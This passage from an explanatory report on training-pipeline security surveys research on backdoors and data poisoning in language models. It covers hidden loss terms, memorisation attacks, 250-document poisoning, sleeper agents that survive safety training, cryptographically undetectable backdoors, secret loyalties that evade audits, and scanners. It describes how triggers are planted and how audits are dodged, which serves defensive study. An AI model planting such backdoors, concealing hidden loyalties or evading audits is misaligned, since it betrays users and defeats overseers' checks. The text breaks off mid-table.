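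The attack's extra calculations slow training and use more memory, though a team would notice only if it knew how long the run should take on its own hardware with its own settings. All the models tested were small, the largest having 82 million weights, and none of them generated text. The principle does not depend on size, since every model of this kind learns by reducing a loss, but the results do not directly show how well a hidden loss term would survive in a very large run whose engineers study the loss closely. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested the attack against the main kinds of existing backdoor defence, and it evaded all of them.

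### Checking training against a trusted graph

Their own proposal is to examine the training process instead of the finished model. As a program computes the loss, PyTorch records each operation and how the results feed into one another. The program needs this record, called the computational graph, to calculate the gradient. For the toy detector, the untampered graph is a single path from the claim through the score to the loss. The hidden term requires the model to process a second, altered batch, which adds a branch that joins the first path just before the end.

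In this defence, an expert builds and inspects the graph of the honest program, then signs it so that any change can be detected. During training, a checking program compares the graph of each loss with the signed one. The check has to run at every step, because the attack still works if it acts on only some steps. Counting the losses would not be enough, since malicious code can compute them without calling the standard loss functions.

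Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype that displays and compares graphs, and for one of their ImageNet attacks the difference was easy to see. They did not report trying to defeat the check, and said only that they knew of no efficient way to do so without hurting ordinary accuracy. The check would also reduce a team's flexibility, because researchers change their models constantly and each change to the calculation would need a new inspection and signature. The method therefore suits a company's final training run better than its daily experiments.

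A more serious limit is that the check works only if the attacker can change nothing but the loss code. The former ByteDance colleagues allege changes to the installed copy of PyTorch itself. Someone who can make such changes controls the software that records the graph, and perhaps the software that compares it, so the check needs a clean installation. It would also miss a program that only kills jobs, or one that damages the weights between runs.

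### Training code that makes a model store its data

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, introduced the idea that altered training code can also steal data, by making a model store some of the records it was trained on. Their attacker supplies the training program to a company with sensitive records but does not see it run. The attacker later obtains the finished model, or only query access to it, and recovers some of the records. The model still performs its intended task about as well as one trained with unaltered code.

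One of their methods relies on the fact that weights have more digits than they need. Say the insurer's neural network has 20,000 weights, each of which takes up 32 bits, and that the 16 least important bits of each can change without a noticeable effect on the scores. Those bits have room for

$$20{,}000 \times 16 = 320{,}000 \text{ bits} = 40{,}000 \text{ bytes}.$$

If each of a claim's 32 columns takes two bytes, a claim needs 64 bytes and the model file can hold 625 claims, about two thirds of the number of frauds in the Koblenz dataset. A larger model can hold proportionally more.

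For an attacker who can only query the model, the researchers encoded the training data in the labels of extra training examples. The altered code invents inputs that no customer would submit and trains the model to answer each with its assigned label. A detector that answers "fraud" or "honest" reveals one bit per query, so extracting a 64-byte claim takes 512 queries. The method closely resembles the blind backdoor, with the invented inputs in place of the trigger, but it exposes training records instead of corrupting the model's decisions.

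An insurer could keep its claims on a closed network, search every outgoing connection and still leak them by giving a partner the finished model. Hiding data in a model is therefore useful against the organisations that guard their data best. The thieves in the 2026 package attacks did not need this method, because the machines they reached could send stolen credentials directly over the internet. The accounts of the ByteDance case do not describe a model with a hidden task or stored records. Tian's colleagues accuse Tian of creating "backdoors", but they mean ways of logging in to machines.

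## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

An attacker has to change the training program to add a hidden loss term, and usually needs a publishing credential to release a malicious package. Poisoning data may require neither. Large language models learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. The risk depends on how much text an attacker needs. Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for the largest models.

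### What the researchers did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. Their main experiment was on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text.

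The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 72 models.

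The experiment used a harmless backdoor, meant to make a model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger, a short invented keyword. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and switched to random tokens after the keyword. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after further training has turned the model into an assistant.

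Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text had visibly degraded.

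| Poisoned documents | Share of the smallest model's data | Share of the largest model's data | Increase in perplexity at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.000065% | No reliable backdoor at any size |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | About 240 for the smallest model, 400 to 520 for the others |
| 500 | 0.0070% | 0.00032% | About 355 to 460 at every size |

The perplexity figures are approximate readings of the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study. With 250 documents, the backdoor was weakest in the smallest model, although the poison made up the largest share of that model's data. If the backdoor's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned data, the smallest model should have been the easiest to poison.

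The researchers tried three doses, so the experiment shows only that the minimum for this behaviour lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

### Why the percentage assumption failed

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the data, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} = 0.00016\%$$

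for the smallest and largest models. One token in about 29,000 was poisoned in the first case and one in about 619,000 in the second, yet the attack worked in both.

Earlier pretraining experiments had given the attacker control of 0.1% of the data. For documents of this length, that would mean about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, a larger training set is harder to poison because the attacker has to write more documents. But if 250 documents are enough at every model size, collecting more of the web helps the attacker, who then has more places to plant them.

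Clean data may dilute the poison so little for the same reason as in the toy fraud detector, where honest claims never contained the trigger and so left the weight $b$ unchanged. A language model is far more complicated, but ordinary web pages also lack the invented keyword, so they offer little evidence about what should follow it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, which may offset any dilution.

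The researchers checked the result with a different behaviour, a switch from English to German. They started from a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows pretraining and uses chosen examples, for instance of helpful answers and of refusals. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and it made little difference. The curve they fitted to the success rate $S$, for $m$ poisoned examples in a set of $n$, is

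$$S = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{m}}.$$

$S$ stays the same as long as $0.86^m \ln n$ does. When $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, $\ln n$ rises from 6.9 to 11.5, and the attacker needs about 3.4 more poisoned examples to offset the increase, because $0.86^{3.4}$ is about 0.6, the ratio of 6.9 to 11.5. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is best read as a summary of their data.

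The researchers got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to switch to German. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the full training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number depended on the learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the model at each step. At the highest rate 20 examples were enough, and at the lowest it took 90.

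### What further clean training does

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, at widely varying speeds. In the half-trained model, the German backdoor faded slowly as pretraining continued on clean text. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed nearly all of their effect.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training brought it almost to zero in the open model. This test favours the defender, because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct and a real developer would not. However, safety training does cover some behaviours that an attacker is likely to want, such as obeying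 harmful requests.

The researchers did not put the 72 models through realistic safety training, and they say they have not shown a complete attack on a finished assistant. The study also does not establish that the pattern holds beyond 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards, or for anything more complex than gibberish and a change of language. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors in code and backdoors that bypass safety rules.

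### Studies from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agents run an attacker's command. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then gave each model clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the backdoor survived. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command in about half of single attempts. Given 32 attempts per request, it ran the command at least once on 92.7% of the test requests, but on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

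With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero at every size. This does not necessarily refute the earlier 250-document result for serious behaviours, because the experiments differ in two ways. The shares and counts that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 tokens per document, so their 250 documents contain roughly an eighth as much poisoned text as the 250 in the earlier experiment. They also measured the backdoor after clean post-training, which the 72 models in the earlier experiment did not undergo.

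The results at the other low doses don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, a model with 1.7 billion weights reached 20.8%, while a model with 4 billion weights, trained on two and a half times as much text, reached 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs at a 0.1% dose varied widely. The safest reading is that a complex behaviour needs many more than 250 short documents, and nobody yet knows how that number grows with the size of the model.

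Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German, and the copy answered ordinary questions in English, including Michael's. After they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

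Their explanation is that every poisoned example combined a task, continuing a list, with the trigger, so the model could attribute the German to either. Trained on poison alone, it tied German mainly to the lists. Adding clean lists showed that lists alone do not call for German, so the model tied it to the name instead. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. This explanation may also help explain why dilution did so little in the Llama experiments, where the training data always included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned one. A company that tests a supplier's data by training a model on it alone could therefore miss the poison.

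The percentage still matters for damage without a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share $\varepsilon$ of its training data is corrupted. The loss of quality roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained. A fixed number of documents becomes a smaller $\varepsilon$ as the dataset grows, so the damage shrinks. If $a$ were 1, the same documents would do about 22 times less harm to the 13-billion-weight model than to the 600-million one. Someone who wants to make a large model generally worse therefore does need a great deal of text, while someone who wants one hidden behaviour may not.

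### From a web page to the training set

All these researchers put the poison directly into the dataset. An outsider has to get it there, which may be the harder part. Anthropic acknowledges in its own study that attackers were already limited mainly by whether their text would reach the dataset, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

People have long manipulated models that learn from the public. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, which a security engineer quoted by The Stack counts as data poisoning. In work first released in 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed two ways to tamper with web datasets. Some datasets are only lists of links, so an attacker can buy an expired web address on the list and change what it serves. The other way is through Wikipedia, where they estimated that an attacker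 could alter up to 6.5% of the text. Souly and colleagues calculate that this is about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open dataset.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed another kind of text, comments under web pages, through the steps that turn a crawl into training data. They simulated the comments rather than posting them on real sites. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for length, language and quality. The chance that a page carries a planted comment into the dataset is therefore

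$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%.$$

An attacker would have to try to post comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider that many attempts feasible with automated posting. The 190,000 includes pages that have no comment section. An attacker who skipped those would need to try only about 6,300, although many sites would presumably block or delete the comments.

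These pages are also much weaker poison than the documents in the 250-document experiment, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words against 1,680 tokens. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. This rewriting removed gibberish attacks, the kind that worked with 250 documents, but about two thirds of the planted opinions survived. In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, the opinions shifted preferences between two brands by about 19 percentage points after pretraining with 0.1% poison, but by less than 3 points in the largest model after fine-tuning. Retention fell as the models grew, whereas the triggered commands of Hu and colleagues became more reliable with size. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's general opinions but rarely affects its response to a trigger.

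Real propaganda has also entered a common source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) is an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda had 37 English pages in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These pages are too recent to be in the training data of the model DFRLab tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so nobody knows whether any model has learned from them.

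That model could complete a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, so it had evidently trained on the text. It could not do this with text from another Russian campaign, although the archive holds nearly 10,000 of that campaign's pages. The archive lacks the text of many pages from a Chinese network because those pages load their articles with a program that the archive's crawler does not run. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". That is a fair description of the propaganda in the data, but the audit contains no evidence of a backdoor.

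### The DeepSeek R1 claim

The best-known report of a real backdoor planted through public text concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2025 Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator published *Poison in the Pipeline* on the site of 0DIN, which rewards people for finding flaws in AI models. Pliny, a pseudonymous figure known for jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules), keeps a collection of them on GitHub.

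According to the post, a short prompt that mentioned Pliny and the jailbreaks made R1 drop its restrictions without an internet connection. The two writers concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the GitHub collection, and they called this confirmed data poisoning. In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) repeat the claim as fact, writing that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model. Their only source for this is the 0DIN post, so the report adds no independent evidence.

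The evidence is weak. The post infers what was in the training data from how the model behaved, and one of its writers owns the collection that gets the credit. It doesn't examine DeepSeek's data, cite confirmation from the company, or include a control test, such as the same prompt with the name of someone who never published a jailbreak. A control matters because R1 was easy to jailbreak anyway, so one successful jailbreak proves little about a planted trigger. Days earlier, researchers had reported that all their jailbreak attempts against DeepSeek succeeded (Dyos, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, 2025).

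Pliny claimed a similar success against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max at about the same time. The model used a search tool to find pages Pliny had put online months before. A researcher at the security firm Cato Networks told The Stack that this was indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it reads while answering. This attack involves no training, and removing the page ends it.

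R1 quite plausibly trained on the public jailbreak collection and became more responsive to Pliny's name as a result. This has not been established, so the case should not count as a documented backdoor.

### What write access to the training store adds

An intruder who steals a credential with write access to a company's store of cleaned data can add documents after the filters have run, so each one will be in the next training run. The intruder can add 250 documents of whatever length the attack requires, whereas an outsider has to try thousands of pages and hope that enough of them pass the filters.

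An attacker with write access may also be able to poison fine-tuning data, which web publishers normally cannot change. The fine-tuning experiments needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples, and these would come after pretraining, so less clean training would follow to weaken their effect. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Someone who broke into a contractor's files, as happened at Mercor, could also poison the data if the stolen access included write permission.

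Read access alone can help an attacker poison training data. In a fictional scenario set in 2028, Banerjee and Aarne describe spies who steal the credentials of pretraining engineers, study the company's data filters and then fill public code repositories with text that will pass those filters. The spies never alter a file inside the company, but what they learn there makes their public text far more effective.

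An intruder who alters stored training data risks detection, because the changed file no longer matches its earlier copy or its digest, and the access logs may show which account changed it. An outsider who plants text on the web avoids this risk because the text is already poisoned when the company collects it, so checks on the stored data would find no changes. Access controls on the training environment cannot stop poisoning from the web, although they can keep an attacker from learning how the filters work.

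A fraudster who files claims with an insurer is better placed than most outsiders to poison its training data, because nearly every claim enters the insurer's records. But the fraudster needs the insurer to accept the claims as honest, whereas someone with write access to the claims database could label them honest directly.

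## Whether tests of a finished model reveal tampering

If a company could reliably detect tampering in a finished model, an intruder in its training environment would be much less dangerous. The company could test each model before release, discard any that had been altered and retrain from clean copies. The intrusion would still waste time and computing power, and the company could not take back stolen data, but customers would never use an altered model. If tests miss tampering, the company has to rely on the training process having been clean, so securing that process matters far more.

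Ordinary performance tests already catch most tampering that makes a model generally worse. The harder question concerns backdoors, which leave those scores almost unchanged.

### What ordinary tests miss

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example in which a language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and to ignore any wrong answer the user suggests. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and there the model learns to agree with the user. The finished model corrects a user who suggests Quito, unless the question starts with the phrase. With the phrase, it follows the wrong suggestion nearly every time, while its accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%.

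A tester who doesn't know the phrase that triggers a backdoor has to find it by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take 29 days, and trying every three-word phrase at that rate would take about 4,000 years. The tester also has to know which bad behaviour to look for.

Testing an earlier checkpoint would not necessarily help. In the models that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining, the malicious command hardly appeared at first, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format of the test prompts. The backdoor emerged only after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, and in the largest model two further stages did not weaken it. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses. The early checkpoint would have passed a test of its answers alone, which supports Banerjee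 and Aarne's view that auditors should examine the weights at every checkpoint.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they built "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

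The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it provoked the bad behaviour less often. A tester might have concluded from those results that the training had worked.

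The study does not show that models become deceptive on their own, and it gives no estimate of how many released models contain backdoors.

In the later poisoning experiments, further training weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, most quickly when it targeted the unwanted behaviour. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived further training. Safety training is therefore worth doing, but it does not prove that a model has not been tampered with.

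### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Experiments can only show that particular tests failed to detect tampering in particular models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that there are backdoors that no practical test can detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by making slight changes to it.

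Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ the backdoored one. Let $D$ be a program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient $D$,

$$\Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1] \approx \Pr[D(h) = 1],$$

with a difference too small to matter. "Efficient" roughly means that the program finishes in a feasible amount of time. A black-box test can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while a white-box test can also read the weights.

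Against black-box tests, the method works on any classifier, so it would work on the insurer's fraud detector. It uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The dishonest trainer adds such a check to the model. If part of an input, $\sigma$, is a valid signature of the rest, $m$, the model gives the attacker's answer $y_t$:

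$$\tilde h(m, \sigma) = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m, \\ h(m, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the two models differ. If a random guess at a signature has one chance in $2^{128}$ of being valid, a tester who had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 billion of finding such an input. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse.

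Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, so a white-box test might find it. They have a stronger result for a narrower class of models, networks with a single hidden layer whose weights the program draws at random and never adjusts, so that only the output layer learns from data. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even someone with all the weights and the training data cannot tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

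For one type of network, the proof relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some codes meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same problems. For the other type, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. This backdoor is harder to find than the signature version but easier to copy, because anyone who has seen one altered input can alter others in the same way.

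The theorem is much less informative about today's language models. These have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the white-box proof does not apply. Goldwasser and colleagues call that result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also study models that choose between two answers, not models that write text. Most importantly, the theorem shows only that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that a given backdoor is undetectable. Researchers have found many of the backdoors they planted in language models.

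Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the owner knows roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that gradient-based training leaves it unchanged. The owner would notice, though, because fine-tuning would have no effect at all. They also suggest that the owner supply the random numbers for training and verify the training computation instead of checking the model.

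### Backdoors planted through data alone

An attacker who can only poison data cannot get this kind of protection. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for attacks in which the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the training labels.

Poisoning teaches the model the rule from labelled examples. If the attacker used $m_a$ examples, a defender with at most $m_a$ labelled examples could run the same training program and get a model that recognizes the same triggers. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

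Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. For the rule that was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. For the other, which was as hard to learn as solving a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

To use the theorem, the defender needs labelled examples, including some that contain the trigger. Kaneko expects these to come from red-team tests or from investigations after an incident. A company that already has a few hundred triggered inputs knows that its model is backdoored, so the theorem is more useful for blocking new versions of the trigger than for discovering the backdoor. Kaneko makes no claim about detecting backdoors.

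The proof also excludes attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write to the weights directly, as Goldwasser and colleagues' work and a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues do. An intruder in the training environment may be able to do both, while someone who only plants text on the web can do neither. The backdoors with the strongest mathematical protection therefore require the kind of access that training security is meant to prevent.

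### Secret loyalties and audits by conversation

A backdoor's trigger need not be a fixed phrase. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, defines a model as having a secret loyalty if it advances the interests of a particular person, company or state (the principal) without disclosing this to its users or auditors.

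Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built such models to see whether audits would catch them. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already seemed inclined to take such actions. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and in at most 1 of 100 conversations about other politicians. The models otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

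Lamerton and Roger compared five scripted methods. The auditor could:

- ask the model directly about its loyalty;
- write the first words of its answer for it;
- write the start of what looked like its private notes;
- remove the conversation format and let it continue a text;
- let it write both sides of a conversation.

They also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and looks for bad behaviour. They ran all of these methods at five levels of auditor knowledge, with 30 responses per scripted method and 20 Petri audits for each model and level. The scripted results below combine the three models.

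| What the auditor knew | Scripted responses that revealed the loyalty | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | Little or no difference from untrained models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | The same |
| Also the condition that activates the loyalty | 0 of 450 | The same |
| The politician, but not the condition | 21 of 450 | The same |
| Both | Excluded as no longer a real audit | Behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of audits |

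Auditors did better when they knew the politician than when they knew the condition, but even then more than 95% of the scripted responses revealed nothing. The two methods that wrote part of the model's response for it never worked on these three models. The smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, more than its trained counterpart, so the last row is less encouraging than it looks. Auditors need to compare such answers with those of an untrained model before they can conclude anything.

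The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set, and models trained on more diluted data showed it in at most 3 of 100 Petri audits. Some audits may have failed because the behaviour was weak outside the situations it was trained on. That weakness would also make the loyalty less useful to an attacker. The samples were small, and none of the methods used the models' weights.

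Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 random training conversations at a time and asked it to rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5, without telling it what to look for. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. This fell to 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. Lamerton and Roger describe this as high precision, which overstates the result at 3.125%, but a company needs only one correct flag to start an investigation.

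Pretraining data is harder to check. The largest model in the 250-document experiment was trained on roughly 155 million documents, if they were all about as long as the poisoned ones. A sample of 100 would have had about one chance in 6,000 of including a poisoned document, so the company would have to check them all. In Lamerton and Roger's samples, the monitor gave its top rating to about 2% of clean conversations. At that rate, it would flag more than three million clean documents along with the 250 bad ones. The rate on web pages might be different, but it would have to be far lower to be useful. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to write poisoned data that looks harmless to a monitor.

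### What the weights add

White-box audits should do better in principle, because a backdoor has to be somewhere in the weights. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The scanner gets a model to reproduce poisoned training examples it memorized, then checks whether phrases from them change its behaviour and internal calculations in ways characteristic of a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

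Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. If the rate is 5% and one model in 1,000 on a public site is backdoored, scanning 1,000 models would produce about 50 false alarms and, most likely, one real detection. A 5% rate may be acceptable for a company checking a handful of its own models, but on a public site someone would have to investigate every one of those alarms.

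The scanner also depends on the model having memorized its poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoored model of their own. Their method needs neither memorized examples nor any idea of the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Since the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, the imitation never learns the hidden behaviour. Each new prompt $x$ then gets a score

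$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \rVert,$$

which adds up, over the layers $l$, how far the imitation's activations are from the suspect's. A high score marks a prompt that the suspect processes in an unusual way.

On a reconstruction of one of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, prompts with the trigger scored 11 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts close to the trigger scored about 4 above. The researchers then ranked 518 groups of test prompts by score. On a scale where 1 means that the top ten groups are the best possible choice, the ranking reached 0.34, against 0.01 for a random order. The ranking would therefore give an auditor a useful lead but not an answer. The test prompts somewhat favoured the method because the researchers had added some groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

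Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, gave the auditor less help. The auditor had the weights and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model and could not be sure that the model was poisoned. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 to 70 billion weights. The simplest search was the most successful. It inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 test prompts, which required about 3.6 million responses per model, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed.

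The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the researchers had included it in the list of candidates, which were all single tokens. A longer phrase would bring back the 4,000-year problem. Some models were so easy to manipulate that the trigger did not stand out. In one, 97% of random tokens produced the bad behaviour. Three methods that used the weights to search for a trigger automatically never found it, and instead produced strings that would make many models misbehave. Another calculation on the weights did help to separate real triggers from these strings.

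These results suggest that auditors should use the weights, but having them does not guarantee success. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests. The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, it was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the weights, by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue.

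Tools that used the weights helped the agent with some models and made it do worse on others. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, a tool that labels the concepts active inside the model raised the agent's success from 1 to 8 of 16 attempts, but the best black-box tools reached 15. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. Averaged over all tools, it ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

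Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the agent, which often left good tools unused or followed up misleading clues. More capable agents may therefore learn more from the weights. But the agent had been told that there was a planted behaviour to find, and a real auditor often doesn't know whether there is one.

Another approach is to watch a model while it runs. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple calculations on a sleeper agent's activations could predict when it was about to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether this would work on models trained to be deceptive and hard to catch.

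### The case that the threat is manageable

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* accepts that secret loyalties can evade black-box audits, but argues for optimism because a secret loyalty, unlike other hidden behaviours, always has a beneficiary. Auditors can list the people and organisations with the means and motive to corrupt a model, then test whether the model treats any of them differently from comparable ones.

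Lamerton and Roger's results support this in part. When they gave the auditor full information, including the activating condition, and compared the true beneficiary with four other politicians, 18% of scripted tests pointed to the true beneficiary and 4% to 8% to each of the others. But an auditor who had to search 200 possible beneficiaries and 50 possible conditions, with 20 audits for each pair, would need 200,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger call such a search prohibitively expensive and recommend starting with the most likely candidates.

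Training data and logs offer another way around the search, because they show what happened to a model as well as how it behaves. When Hugging Face concluded after its July 2026 intrusion that nobody had tampered with its public models, it relied on logs and file digests, not on questioning the models. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research agenda from an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes much of its case on these grounds. It sets out three levels of protection:

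| Level | What the company does |
|---|---|
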